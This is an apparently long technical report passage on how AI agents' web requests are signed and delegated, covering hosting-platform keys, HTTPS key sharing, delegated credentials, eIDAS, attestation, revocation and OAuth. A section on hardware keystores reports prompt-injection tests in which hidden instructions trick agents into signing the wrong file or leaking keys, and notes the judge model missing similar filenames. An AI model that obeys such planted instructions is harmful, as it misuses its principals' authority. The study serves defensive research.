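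Two smaller platforms claim less for their signatures. Anchor Browser's *Cloudflare Web Bot Auth* tells customers that the feature signs all their requests "as Anchor Browser", and Notte says it signs every request with its own credentials. As with AgentCore, the customer turns on signing with one option.

Kernel, another company that rents out browsers, lets customers use their own keys. Kernel's *Web Bot Auth* instructs the customer to generate a key pair and publish the public key on the customer's own domain. The hotel site would then receive a signature that names exampletravel.example. But Kernel signs requests with a Chrome extension that needs the private key. The extension runs in a browser on Kernel's machines, so Kernel could copy the key even though Example Travel generated it.

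An operator can avoid this by running the browser itself. Lightpanda makes browser software that accepts the user's private key and key directory address, and signs each outgoing request. If Example Travel installs the software on its own server, no hosting platform needs the key.

#### Goose

Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block, is harder to classify. Cloudflare included it in the first group of signed agents, alongside ChatGPT agent, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Lee wrote that all four belonged in the class because end customers used their remote browsers, but in the same announcement Block's Douwe Osinga described Goose as a tool designed to run locally.

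Lee's announcement does not name the holder of Goose's signing key, so it is unclear what a signature from Goose would prove. There are several possibilities:

- *Block puts a private key in the program.* Anyone can download Goose, extract the key and sign as Goose from any other software.
- *Block keeps the key on a server.* Each copy of Goose has to ask the server for signatures, and the server needs a way to tell a real copy from an imitation. Since the source code is public, this is difficult.
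- *Each user has a key.* Nobody can sign in another user's name, but websites see a separate identity for every user and have no proof that any of them is running Goose.
- *Goose uses a remote browser, and its host signs.* The signature then identifies the host.

Shared signatures suit platforms better than local agents, partly because a platform can store the signing key where users of its hosted product can't read it. When an open-source program runs on users' own computers, they can read any key it contains.

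### A customer's key that the platform can invoke

AWS already has a service that signs with a key belonging to the customer, though not for web browsing. AgentCore Identity helps agents obtain access to data behind a login system. AWS's *Authenticate with Private Key JWT using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs to read a person's order history. If Example Travel used it, the process would be as follows:

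1. Example Travel creates a key pair in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which stores private keys and signs with them on request. It registers the public key with its identity provider, the system that controls access to the orders.
2. The agent asks AgentCore Identity for access.
3. AgentCore Identity writes a short-lived statement that identifies the agent's application, and asks KMS to sign it.
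4. KMS returns the signature. The private key stays inside KMS.
5. AgentCore Identity sends the signed statement to the identity provider, which verifies the signature and issues an access token.
6. The agent uses the token to read the orders.

AgentCore Identity can use the key to sign but can't copy it. If Example Travel stops trusting the service, it can withdraw the service's permission to use the key or disable the key. With Kernel's arrangement, it would have to remove the public key from its directory and wait for websites to check the directory again.

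Example Travel grants the permission in a key policy, a list of rules about who may use the key. AWS supplies a rule that applies only to requests made through AgentCore Identity. That restriction doesn't affect other rules, so the company's administrators can still sign with the key directly if another rule allows it.

KMS also logs each signature. AWS's sample log entry shows which key and algorithm were used, and that AgentCore made the request. It does not show the text of the statement, because AgentCore sent KMS only a digest. Example Travel could therefore use the log to prove when AgentCore had used its key, but would need other records to find out what AgentCore had signed.

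AWS permits a variation in which the identity provider generates the key pair and gives the private key to the customer, who imports it into KMS. This is less secure because the private key has existed outside KMS and the identity provider may have kept a copy.

Since 1 June 2026, AWS customers have been able to create and manage the secrets that AgentCore Identity uses, which AWS previously did for them, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now allows you to bring your own secrets* (2026). Customers have no such choice over the signing key in AgentCore Browser.

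Using the KMS method for browsing would require more calls to KMS, because each new signature needs one. An agent needs a new access token only occasionally, but a browser may send dozens of requests to load a single page. The browser could make fewer calls by reusing one signature for every request to the same site, but it would have to leave the page and the contents out of the signature, which makes replay easier.

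### The case for platform signing

Platform signing is much easier for the customer. Without it, Example Travel would have to generate a key pair, protect the private key, publish a directory, replace the key from time to time and apply to each bot-screening company separately. AWS advertises that its customers can start immediately without doing any of this. A small travel company might also be worse than Amazon at protecting a key. For the hotel site, a shared signature is better than none, because the site's operator can at least tell which platform to contact.

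Having one company to contact is useful in itself. The hotel site would find it easier to deal with one platform than with hundreds of small companies, some of which may not answer e-mail. Cloudflare requires verified bots to provide a contact method. A platform can also suspend a customer's account, which stops that customer's signed traffic to every website, while the hotel site can only block requests to itself.

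Platforms have a reason to act on complaints. Lee and Elmore wrote in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* (August 2026) that bots that abuse their trusted status on Cloudflare's network will lose it. Cloudflare's grounds for removing a service include unpatched vulnerabilities and traffic that doesn't match the service's stated purpose. When a platform uses one key for all its customers, a few bad ones could cause the rest to lose access, so the platform has to watch what its customers do. The disadvantage for Example Travel is that it may lose access because of something another company did.

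A shared key also protects privacy. If a person rents a browser for a personal agent and signs with an individual key, every website the agent visits receives the same identity. A hotel site, a pharmacy and a newspaper could compare their logs and learn that one person had visited all three. Replacing the key would not help if the signing address stayed the same. With the platform's shared key, the signature doesn't distinguish this person from the platform's other customers, although cookies and logins still might.

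Companies may want this protection as well. A hotel site that recognises Example Travel's agent could quote it higher prices, or show a competitor's agent something different. But this anonymity also makes a fraudulent booking hard for the site to trace. The customer is anonymous only to websites, since the platform knows whose account each browser belongs to.

### Four arrangements for the Lisbon booking

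When the hotel site verifies the signature on the Lisbon booking, it learns nothing about the traveller in any of the four arrangements below. It also learns nothing about the developer, because Example Travel rents the browser. If the developer instead rented browsers for all the travel companies that used its product, a customer-specific key would identify the developer but not the travel company.

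The last column lists who could produce a signature that the site might accept for an Example Travel booking, apart from Example Travel acting properly.

| Arrangement | What the site learns about the platform | What the site learns about the operator | Who could sign falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| One platform key for all customers | Its domain, browserhost.example | It uses browserhost.example | Any other customer, the platform, or a thief with the platform's key |
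| A separate key for each customer, which the platform holds | Its domain, if the directory is there; otherwise nothing | A stable customer identity, or the domain exampletravel.example if the directory is there | The platform, a thief who copies the key from it, or an intruder in Example Travel's account |
| Example Travel's key in a key-management service, which the platform can invoke | Nothing | The domain exampletravel.example | The platform while it has permission, an intruder in either company's systems, or the key-management service |
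| A key that only Example Travel can use | Nothing | The domain exampletravel.example | A dishonest employee of Example Travel, or a thief with its key |

In the first arrangement, Other Travel Ltd can pose as Example Travel Ltd without breaking into anything. It can rent a browser from the same platform, enter "Example Travel Ltd" in the booking form and receive a genuine signature on the request. The hotel site should therefore never bill Example Travel based on the platform's shared key alone. It needs other evidence that the request came from Example Travel, such as a login to Example Travel's account.

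A separate key stops Other Travel from doing this, provided the platform keeps its customers' accounts apart. Example Travel can then reasonably agree to pay for bookings signed with the key, but it also accepts the risk that the platform makes a mistake or has a dishonest employee.

The third arrangement reduces that risk because the platform can't keep using the key after Example Travel withdraws permission. It helps less if one company runs both the browser and the key-management service, as AWS would, because Example Travel would then be relying on that company to keep two of its own departments separate.

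The fourth is difficult to combine with a rented browser. For each request, the platform would have to send the text to be signed to a server at Example Travel, which would sign it and return the signature. If the server signed everything it received, the platform could still get a signature on any request, so the server would have to compare each request with a booking that the agent was supposed to make. The signature would also have to cover the body of the request, because otherwise the platform could change the booking after it was signed, for example from two nights to twenty.

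The hotel site can't tell from a signature which of these arrangements is in use. If the public key is in the directory at exampletravel.example, the headers look the same whether the private key is on the platform's machines, in a key-management service or on a server in Example Travel's office.

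## Showing who controls a key that someone else stores

Website owners were giving their private keys to hosting companies long before AI agents signed requests. When a browser opens an encrypted connection to exampletravel.example, the server has to sign with the private key for that domain's certificate. If a hosting company runs the server, it normally needs the key, and visitors see the same certificate whoever holds the key.

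### Key sharing on the web

*Measurement and Analysis of Private Key Sharing in the HTTPS Ecosystem* (Cangialosi, Chung and colleagues, 2016) measured how common key sharing was, using 74 scans of the IPv4 internet from October 2013 to March 2015. The scans contained about 5.1 million valid website certificates for 2.6 million domains.

No public record shows who holds which key, so the researchers inferred it from ownership. They grouped domains whose registration records shared contact e-mail addresses, excluding those of privacy services, and found about 1.2 million organisations. They then looked up who owned the IP addresses where each certificate appeared. If the owner was not the organisation on the certificate, they counted the key as shared.

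By this measure, 76.5% of organisations shared at least one private key with an outside host. An attacker who broke into one well-chosen host could have reached keys for 60.2% of the thousand most popular domains, and breaking into ten could have exposed keys for 45.3% of all domains in the study. Both figures assume that a break-in exposes every customer's key, which the researchers thought only an extremely powerful attacker could achieve.

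The method also counts companies that keep their own locked servers on someone else's network, though the researchers believed such cases were rare. The percentages describe the web more than a decade ago and are a poor guide to current rates.

Some hosts put unrelated customers on one certificate with one private key. One such certificate covered dozens of customers, including an agrochemical company, an automobile association and a workout programme. Researchers inferred that usually only the host had the key and could revoke the certificate. An agent platform that signs for all its customers with one key is in a similar position, except that the shared certificate at least listed the customers' domains.

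Giving a host control of a key sometimes made the key safer. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a software bug that could leak servers' private keys. Hosts that managed their customers' certificates were slower to revoke the vulnerable ones at first, but after about eight days they had revoked a larger share than customers who managed their own. These hosts varied widely, since 66% revoked none of their vulnerable certificates and the best revoked 94%.

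### Trustico's copies of its customers' keys

In February 2018 Trustico, a certificate reseller, asked the certification authority DigiCert to revoke about 50,000 certificates that customers had ordered through Trustico. Rowley (2018) gave DigiCert's account in *How do you handle mass revocation requests?*, a post to a Mozilla mailing list. DigiCert at first refused because it regarded the customers, not Trustico, as the subscribers, the parties that industry rules treat as the certificates' owners. It wanted either the customers' authorisation or evidence that someone had compromised the keys.

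On 27 February Trustico sent DigiCert a file of 23,000 private keys. DigiCert confirmed that the keys matched the certificates and arranged to revoke those certificates the next day, because the rules give an authority only 24 hours to do so once it has such evidence. In a public statement, DigiCert (2018) said that Trustico's chief executive had e-mailed the keys and that there were about 20,000 of them. DigiCert did not revoke the certificates for which it had received no key.

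A customer explained on the mailing list that Trustico could have obtained the keys through its website, which offered to generate a key pair and a PKCS #10 request for anyone ordering a certificate. Trustico kept the private keys in "cold storage" so that it could revoke certificates, according to a company statement that a reader quoted under *E-Mailing Private HTTPS Keys* (2018), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog. The signatures on the PKCS #10 requests were valid, and the authority could not tell from them that the reseller had made them or had kept a copy of the key.

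Rowley asked the list who the subscriber is when a reseller is involved, and suggested the key holder. That doesn't settle the Trustico case, because both Trustico and its customers held the keys. Zane Lucas of Trustico replied that DigiCert's own agreement made the reseller the subscriber, and denied that anyone had compromised the keys. Peter Bowen, another contributor, argued that a certificate naming a company belongs to that company. He wrote that if a certificate names only a domain, the subscriber is whoever accepted the authority's terms. The answer depended on contracts, which were not in the certificates or the signatures.

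Trustico could have proved that it had the keys by signing a statement with each one instead of e-mailing them. A researcher can do the same when reporting a leaked key.

### Keyless TLS and delegated credentials

Keyless TLS, which Cloudflare introduced in 2014, lets a host serve an encrypted website without holding the owner's long-term key. The owner keeps the key on its own server, and whenever a visitor connects, the host asks that server for the signature it needs to open the connection. The owner can end the arrangement by refusing further requests. But the server typically receives only a digest of the connection's opening messages, so it can't check what the host will do next. The host can still read and change everything that passes between the visitor and the website.

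Barnes, Iyengar and colleagues (2023), in *Delegated Credentials for TLS and DTLS*, describe the other method, which avoids contacting the owner for every connection. If Example Travel Ltd uses it with a web host, the process could be as follows:

1. The host generates a temporary key pair and sends Example Travel the public key.
2. Example Travel puts the public key, its signature algorithm and an expiry time in a delegated credential, and signs the credential with the private key for its certificate. The signature also covers the whole certificate, so nobody can attach the credential to a different one.
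3. When a visitor connects, the host sends the certificate and the credential, and signs the opening messages with the temporary key.
4. The visitor's browser checks the certificate, uses the certificate's public key to check the credential, and uses the credential's public key to check the host's signature.

The credential can last at most seven days by default, and the host can't issue itself another. Example Travel can't revoke the credential early without revoking its certificate too. The holder can impersonate the website until the credential expires, so Barnes and colleagues advise owners not to give one to a party they don't trust. The visitor can see that the website has delegated a key, but the credential has no field for the host's name.

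Example Travel could do something similar for its agent. The platform, browserhost.example, could generate a key pair, and Example Travel could list the public key in its own key directory with a validity period of one week. The platform could sign as exampletravel.example during that week, and Example Travel would decide each week whether to list another key. Example Travel would never have to give the platform a long-term private key or share one it used elsewhere, though the hotel site still couldn't tell who held the signing key.

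### Remote signing under EU law

The EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014 allows a provider to store a person's signing key on its servers, an arrangement known as remote signing. For an "advanced" electronic signature, the regulation requires a high level of confidence that the signer has sole control over the use of the key. A "qualified" signature also requires a certified device and a special kind of certificate, and has the same legal effect as a handwritten one.

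It may seem odd that a signer can have sole control of a key on someone else's server. The European standard for server signing, EN 419 241, deals with this by adding an activation step. At the stricter of its two levels, signing works roughly like this:

1. The service computes a digest of the document the person wants to sign.
2. The person authenticates, for example with a phone and a PIN, and approves the signature.
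3. This produces activation data that ties together the person, the key and that particular digest.
4. A module inside tamper-protected hardware checks the activation data, and only then lets the key sign the digest.

An employee of the provider can't get a signature on a different document just by sending it to the hardware. The person signing still has to trust the provider to run certified equipment and to have registered the right phone. Even so, that person has much stronger control than Example Travel has when a platform holds a copy of its key and can sign at will.

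An agent that signs unattended would have difficulty meeting the sole-control test on a person's behalf. If the customer must approve each digest, the agent has to wait for each approval. If the customer instead gives the agent the phone's credentials and the PIN, the agent can produce valid activation data for anything it decides to sign. Anyone who can manipulate the agent can then use the key too, so the customer probably doesn't have sole control of it.

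Approving a batch of documents in advance would satisfy the technical check if the documents already existed, but a Lisbon booking doesn't exist until the agent has found a room.

Electronic seals suit companies better than signatures do. Under eIDAS, a seal is the equivalent of a signature for a legal person such as Example Travel Ltd. For an advanced seal, the company must have control of the key, but the regulation leaves out the word "sole", so a company can more plausibly let an automated system apply its seal.

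A qualified seal also creates a legal presumption that the data is intact and that its stated origin is correct. This is close to proof of origin in the strict sense. A Web Bot Auth signature doesn't create this presumption because the scheme doesn't use the qualified certificates it depends on. But the seal identifies only the company, and doesn't show that an employee looked at the booking or that a customer asked for it.

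### Attestation in a certificate request

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware or a platform about where a key is kept or what software is running. It could give a certification authority reason to believe that a key has no copies. Industry rules require companies that sign software to protect their keys in a secure environment. *Use of Remote Attestation with Certification Signing Requests* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as the most pressing reason to use attestation in enrolment. The specification, still a draft in September 2026, adds an attribute to the PKCS #10 request that can contain several attestation statements.

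A hardware security module, or HSM, is a device that stores keys and signs with them on request. Fiset, Ounsworth and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Encoding for Hardware Security Modules*, propose a common format for the evidence that such devices produce. With both drafts in use, Example Travel could obtain a certificate for a key in an HSM as follows:

1. *Random value.* The authority sends Example Travel's software a nonce, so that the software can't reuse old evidence. Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*, specify how to supply it.
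2. *Query.* The software passes the nonce to the HSM and asks for evidence about a particular key.
3. *Facts about the key.* The HSM collects the public key and several settings, such as whether it generated the key itself and whether anyone can export it. It can add its own model and firmware version.
4. *Attestation signature.* The HSM signs these facts and the nonce with a separate attestation key. A certificate, usually from the manufacturer, shows that the attestation key belongs to a genuine device.
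5. *Certificate request.* The software puts the evidence in the PKCS #10 request, and the HSM signs the request with the new private key.
6. *Checks.* The authority verifies both signatures, the manufacturer's certificate, the nonce and the settings. It also compares the public key in the evidence with the one in the request.

If a key has "extractable" set to false, nobody can export it now, but someone may have exported it earlier and then changed the setting. A separate setting, "never-extractable", rules this out for the key's time in the device. The authority should also check the setting "local", which is true if the HSM generated the key. If Example Travel imported the key from a file, the file may still exist.

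Comparing the public keys in the last step is just as important. Suppose an administrator generates one key in the HSM and another in an ordinary file, then sends the HSM's evidence with a request for the second key. The evidence is genuine and the request has a valid signature, but they concern different keys. The IETF's *EAT Key Attestation* (2026), another draft, calls this key substitution. This attack is unrelated to Ayer's, in which the attacker constructs a new key to fit an existing signature.

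An authority that needs to check more than one fact has to connect several statements in the same way. Ounsworth and colleagues give the example of a policy that requires an HSM on a company-owned machine in good condition. A request might contain one statement that an HSM generated the key, another that a certain machine belongs to the company, and a third that a machine has the latest security updates. All three could be true even if the HSM was in a different machine. The authority has to confirm that the first statement is about the key in the request and that the other two are about the machine containing the HSM.

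The hotel site would probably never see any of this evidence. Ounsworth and colleagues recommend that authorities keep it out of published certificates because it can reveal details of a company's equipment. The site would have to read the authority's published policy to learn what the authority requires. If Example Travel lists its key in a Web Bot Auth directory without requesting a certificate for it, no authority checks where the key is stored.

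The facts about a key in Fiset and colleagues' format don't identify the people or programs that can order a signature. The "purpose" setting shows that a key can sign, but not for whom. If browserhost.example keeps Example Travel's key in its own HSM, the evidence about the key can be the same whether Example Travel or browserhost.example has the password.

Software attestation can narrow down who controls the key. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can refuse to use a key unless the machine started with approved software. Combined with evidence about the running program, this could show that only a certain version of the booking agent can use the key. But, like SPIRE's inspection of programs, attestation can't show whether the agent is following the customer's request or hidden instructions on a web page.

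### Tests of hardware keys with manipulated agents

In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) at Huawei moved an agent's private keys into a hardware keystore and let the agent request signatures as one of its tools. Nobody could then trick the agent into revealing a key, but someone could still use hidden instructions to trick it into signing the wrong document. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because it has real authority and someone else misdirects it.

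Their main defence is to record what the operator wants before the agent reads anything from outside. The operator computes the hash of the document to sign and registers it with a program that stands between the agent and the keystore. The agent cannot register hashes itself. When it later requests a signature, the program compares the document's hash with the registered one and rejects the request if they differ. If the operator has registered nothing, a person must approve the request. A second language model, the judge, also compares each request with the user's original instruction and can block it.

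For the main test, Sambrook and Sovio combined three ordinary signing tasks with four attacks. Three attacks tried to get a signature on the wrong file, and the fourth tried to read out a private key. They ran each combination four times on each of three models, for 144 trials without the protections and 144 with them. In further tests, they delivered the attack through a false description of one of the agent's tools, and they switched off some defences to test the others.

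| Test | Attack success without protection | Attack success with protection | What stopped the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator registered the hash (three models together) | 18.1% | 0% | The hash did not match, or there was no key file to read |
| No hash, approval required (two models) | 86.7% and 100% | 0% | Requests waited for an approval that never came |
| No hash, judge only, wrong file has an unrelated name (two models) | 90% and 90% | 0% | The judge |
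| No hash, judge only, wrong file has a plausible name (two models) | 76.7% and 73.3% | 80% and 66.7% | Nothing |

The user had asked for a signature on "contract.txt". When the attacker chose the similar file name "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the judge did not block it in any of 60 trials. Sambrook and Sovio therefore use the judge to reduce the number of approvals people have to handle, and do not rely on it for security.

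The researchers told the models to follow all instructions and left out a fourth model that had resisted all but one of 48 attacks, so the 18.1% does not estimate how often agents in general fall for such attacks. The 0% in the first row follows almost automatically from comparing hashes. In the second row, the test system let requests expire, while in separate tests of legitimate work it approved requests automatically. The experiment therefore shows that dangerous requests reached the approval stage, but not that a busy employee would have rejected them.

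The researchers ran the attacks with a software emulator of a keystore. They tested a real TPM only in normal operation, and it passed. Using the emulator probably made little difference to the attacks' success rates, since the checks run outside the chip. But the emulator was faster: a signature with a registered hash took about 10 milliseconds on it and 350 on the TPM. The judge added roughly another second. Sambrook and Sovio intend the system for infrequent, valuable signatures, so it could suit a hotel booking but not ordinary browsing.

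The operator usually can't register a hash for a booking in advance because it doesn't know the exact request. Sambrook and Sovio suggest that the same principle could apply to a payment's amount and recipient, which an operator might fix before the agent reads an invoice. Example Travel could set the city, the number of nights and a maximum price in advance, and have the program check the finished booking against them.

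This would give Example Travel control only if it also ran the checking program. If the hosting platform ran it, the platform's administrators could register any booking they liked and then have the key sign it. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype also doesn't protect its log against later changes, so the log would be weak evidence in a dispute over who ordered a signature.

### Stolen keys and revocation

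According to Sambrook and Sovio, the agent framework OpenClaw leaked private keys in under five minutes when an attacker sent an e-mail containing instructions for the agent, during a security crisis in January and February 2026. They attribute such leaks to storing keys in files or memory that the agent's tools can read.

If the keys had been in hardware, the e-mail might have caused the agent to sign something, but could not have extracted them. Recovery would also have been easier, because the owner could have withdrawn the agent's access, as AWS's customers can with a key in KMS. A copied key works until sites stop accepting its signatures. How long the misuse can last depends on what the thief has:

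| What the thief has | What Example Travel can do | How long the thief may be able to use it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the private key for a certificate | Ask the authority to revoke the certificate | Up to 24 hours after the authority has proof, and longer at sites that don't check for revocation |
| A copy of the private key for a delegated credential | Wait, or revoke the whole certificate | Up to seven days by default |
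| A copy of a key listed in a Web Bot Auth directory | Remove the public key from the directory | Until sites fetch the directory again, which may take a day |
| Access to a key in hardware, but no copy | Withdraw the access | Until the withdrawal, plus the remaining life of signatures already made |

If the owner of a stolen key replaces it without revoking it, the thief still has a working credential. Cangialosi and colleagues cite earlier research on Heartbleed that found many vulnerable certificates had not been revoked, including some that would not expire for more than six years.

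A domain's rightful owner may also be unable to prove possession of a certificate's private key when asking for revocation. In the Trustico discussion, Ryan Sleevi described how an unknown party took control of google.tg after an apparent break-in at the domain's registry and obtained a certificate from Let's Encrypt. Google later recovered the domain, but it had never held the certificate's private key, and its servers did not support Let's Encrypt's automated checks. Let's Encrypt consulted outside parties and revoked the certificate on other evidence.

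Sleevi concluded that a strict rule requiring the key or an automated check would have prevented this. If authorities can decide case by case, they can refuse a legitimate request, and if they accept claims without proof, a stranger can disable someone else's website.

After revoking a stolen key, a company may still have to pay for what the thief has already signed. Suppose a thief uses Example Travel's key to book twenty nights in Lisbon at nine o'clock, and the company removes the key from its directory at noon. When the hotel site accepted the booking, the signature was valid and the key was still listed. The site's record of when the request arrived is better evidence of the timing than the date in the signature, which the thief wrote. Whether Example Travel owes for the rooms may then depend on the terms of its contract with the site for bookings made before it reported the theft.

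## Stating on whose behalf an agent acts

Even if only Example Travel Ltd can use its key, the signature on the Lisbon booking doesn't show whether the company wants the room for itself or for a customer. The hotel site needs other signed statements to find that out. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) devised a logic for working out which statements are needed. They were building a computer network in which a request could pass through a user's login, two machines and several programs before it reached a file, and the machine holding the file had to determine who was making the request.

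### The "speaks for" relation

The logic applies to anything that can make a statement, including a person, a company, a domain or a cryptographic key. (Lampson and colleagues call all of these "principals", but here the word keeps its narrower meaning.) It uses two main kinds of formula:

- $A \text{ says } s$ means that party $A$ makes the statement $s$. A request counts as a statement.
- $A \Rightarrow B$ means that $A$ speaks for $B$. If $A$ says something, others may conclude that $B$ says it too.

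With $\supset$ for "implies", the second formula has this consequence:

$$(A \Rightarrow B) \supset \big((A \text{ says } s) \supset (B \text{ says } s)\big).$$

When a signature on $s$ verifies under the public key $K$, the hotel site knows that $K \text{ says } s$. The site has to start from a statement like this because people and companies can address a computer only through a key, a keyboard or some other channel. To get from the key to a name $A$, the site needs a binding of the form $K \Rightarrow A$.

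The formula "$A$ says $s$" means only that others can proceed as though $A$ had said $s$. $A$ may be absent and may never have seen $s$.

New bindings come from the handoff rule:

$$\big(A \text{ says } (B \Rightarrow A)\big) \supset (B \Rightarrow A).$$

Any party $A$ can appoint another party $B$ to speak for it. This gives $A$ no new power over others, since $A$ could have repeated whatever $B$ wanted to say. A party that already speaks for $A$ can also make the appointment. But if Other Travel Ltd signs a statement that its own key speaks for Example Travel, the rule does not apply, because Other Travel does not speak for Example Travel. Lampson and colleagues warn that the rule is too powerful in some cases, for example when $A$ is a group, since any member could then appoint an outsider to speak for everyone.

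A certificate is a statement of the form $K_{ca} \text{ says } (K \Rightarrow A)$, where $K_{ca}$ is the certification authority's key. For the handoff rule to apply, the authority must speak for $A$. This requirement is reasonable because an authority that can certify any key as Example Travel's could certify one of its own and sign as the company.

### Quoting a customer and acting for one

Let $T$ be Example Travel, $U$ the customer and $r$ the request for two nights in Lisbon. If the company tells the hotel site that its customer wants the room, it is quoting the customer. The logic writes this with a vertical bar:

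$$(T \mid U) \text{ says } r \;\equiv\; T \text{ says } (U \text{ says } r).$$

The quotation doesn't prove that the customer said anything, because the company could be mistaken or lying. The customer label that a hosting platform might put in a Forwarded header is a quotation too.

Lampson and colleagues write $T \text{ for } U$ for the company acting on the customer's behalf. This takes two statements, one from each side:

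$$U \text{ says } (T \mid U \Rightarrow T \text{ for } U)$$

$$(T \mid U) \text{ says } (T \mid U \Rightarrow T \text{ for } U)$$

In the first, the customer agrees that Example Travel is acting for them when it quotes them. In the second, the company accepts the role, which it has to do because a request from $T \text{ for } U$ carries the authority of both parties. Example Travel may have a trade discount at the hotel, for instance, and should not give it to a customer by accident.

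The customer could instead say $T \Rightarrow U$, but then everything the company said would count as the customer's statement, even an order for the company's own office chairs. With delegation, only requests that quote the customer count as made on the customer's behalf, and the hotel site can still identify the company as the sender. The site might let $T \text{ for } U$ book a room in the customer's name but not change the password on the customer's account.

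A customer can also limit what they delegate. Lampson and colleagues mention a restricted form of "speaks for" that covers only certain statements, such as requests to read a particular file. For the booking, the delegation might cover only hotel rooms in Lisbon up to €300. Lampson and colleagues also had delegations expire after about 30 minutes, after which the delegate had to ask for a renewal. A conclusion that relies on several statements is valid only until the first of them expires.

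Short-lived delegations are awkward for a program that keeps running after its user has logged out, such as an AI agent that looks for a room overnight. Lampson and colleagues suggested that a separate, always-available service could renew the delegation for the user, who could tell it which jobs to keep alive. They had not worked out the details.

### The statements behind the Lisbon booking

Let $K$ be the key that signed the request and $D$ the domain exampletravel.example. To treat the request as one that Example Travel makes for the customer, the hotel site needs five statements:

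| Statement | Where the site gets it |
|---|---|
| $K \text{ says } (U \text{ says } r)$ | The signed request, which identifies the customer |
| $D \text{ says } (K \Rightarrow D)$ | The key directory at exampletravel.example |
| $T \text{ says } (D \Rightarrow T)$ | A contract or other record that connects the domain with the company |
| $U \text{ says } (T \mid U \Rightarrow T \text{ for } U)$ | The customer's authorisation |
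| $(T \mid U) \text{ says } (T \mid U \Rightarrow T \text{ for } U)$ | The company's acceptance, which it can sign with $K$ |

The derivation goes as follows:

1. By the handoff rule, the directory establishes $K \Rightarrow D$ and the contract establishes $D \Rightarrow T$. The key therefore speaks for the company.
2. The site can replace $K$ with $T$ in the request, which gives $T \text{ says } (U \text{ says } r)$. Example Travel is quoting the customer.
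3. The authorisation and the acceptance together establish $T \mid U \Rightarrow T \text{ for } U$.
4. The site concludes that $(T \text{ for } U) \text{ says } r$.

If Example Travel has agreed to pay for the room, the site can stop after step 2. If the site intends to charge the customer, it also needs the customer's authorisation.

The authorisation is the hardest statement to obtain. The customer would have to sign it with a key $K_U$, and the site would need evidence that $K_U \Rightarrow U$. Most customers have no such key, so practical systems often rely on another party, such as a login service, to report that the customer agreed. In the logic, that party speaks for the customer, because the site would believe the report even if that party had made it up.

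If the hosting platform signed the request with its shared key, the argument fails at the first step, because the directory shows that the key speaks for browserhost.example, and no contract makes the platform speak for Example Travel. The site would need a separate delegation from the company to the platform.

### An agent and a browser both sign

The Web Bot Auth draft lets several parties sign one request, which might seem to provide this delegation. In Meunier and Major's example, a user called Alice has an agent that fetches a page through a remote browser. The agent signs the type of request, the site's name, the path and its own address, agent.alice.example. The browser then signs the same request type, site name and path, along with its own address, browser.example. It also signs the agent's address, the agent's signature and the list of what the agent signed.

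Let $K_A$ be the agent's key, $K_B$ the browser's key and $m$ the request. The site can verify both signatures, which gives it two statements:

$$K_A \text{ says } m \qquad\qquad K_B \text{ says } (K_A \text{ says } m)$$

The second formula simplifies slightly, because the browser also signs $m$ itself. It is an unusually reliable quotation, since the site can check the agent's signature instead of trusting the browser's report.

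Neither formula has the form of a delegation. The agent's signature doesn't mention browser.example, so another browser that obtained a copy of the signed request could add its own signature in the same way. Meunier and Major write that the example records the browser forwarding a request that carries the agent's signature, not the agent authorising the browser to act for it. The browser's signature doesn't authorise the agent either. In general, according to the draft, a signature over another signature "does not express authorization, delegation, or consent".

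If the browser includes the agent's signature in its own, the draft requires it to also sign every part of the request that the agent signed. The list of signed parts contains only their names, such as "path", and the site fills in the values from the request it receives. If the browser signed the list but not the path itself, someone could move all the headers to a request for a different page, and the browser's signature would still verify. If the browser has changed any part that the agent signed, it must leave the agent's signature out of its own.

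For the Lisbon booking, the second signature may not matter much. If Example Travel's agent signs the complete booking with the company's key, the hotel site can attribute it to the company no matter who delivers it. The browser's authority matters only for the parts that the agent did not sign. In the draft's example, those parts include the query string and the body, which neither signature covers.

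An operator could have its agent sign an additional header containing a delegation, such as permission for browserhost.example to submit this booking until 10:05. The draft allows agents to sign extra headers, but it defines no format for delegation and leaves the subject to a separate specification. A hotel site could interpret the header only if it had agreed on the wording with Example Travel.

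### OAuth tokens tied to a key

OAuth uses a login, so the customer does not need a signing key. Suppose the customer has an account with the hotel site. Example Travel's app sends the customer to the hotel's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. The customer logs in there and agrees that the app may make bookings. The server then gives the app a token that identifies the customer, the app and the permitted actions.

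An ordinary token is a bearer token. The IETF has two standards that tie a token to the app's key instead:

- *DPoP* puts a hash of the app's public key in the token. For each request, the app signs a short proof with the private key, and the site checks that the key in the proof matches the hash.
- *Mutual TLS* puts a hash of the app's certificate in the token. The app proves possession of the certificate's private key when it opens the encrypted connection to the site.

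A DPoP proof covers the HTTP method and the URL without its query string, but not the body. It shows that the sender is the token's rightful holder, but anyone who can alter the request in transit could change the details of a booking, for example, without invalidating the proof. Mutual TLS protects the whole request, but only up to the point where the encrypted connection ends.

The customer signs nothing in either case. In the logic, the authorisation server says that the app's key may act for the customer, and the hotel site accepts this because the site lets the server speak for its account holders. Unless the hotel runs the server itself, it has to trust another company to have checked the login and shown the customer what they were agreeing to.

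Both standards, mutual TLS for OAuth (2020) and DPoP (2023), predate the current interest in AI agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) lists DPoP among the existing building blocks for agents that act for people across company boundaries.

### Tokens that name the agent

If a token identifies only the customer, the hotel site can't tell whether the customer or the customer's agent sent a request. RFC 8693, an OAuth standard from 2020, addresses this with token exchange. An agent sends the customer's token to the authorisation server, usually with a token of its own, and receives a new token that names the customer as the subject and the agent in a field called "act", for actor.

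Suppose the booking agent passes the job of finding a room to a second agent. The second agent's token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "customer-77",
  "act": {
    "sub": "search-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "booking-agent" }
  }
}
```

The search agent is acting for customer 77, and the booking agent acted before it. Under the standard, the hotel site must base its decision on the customer and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as background information.

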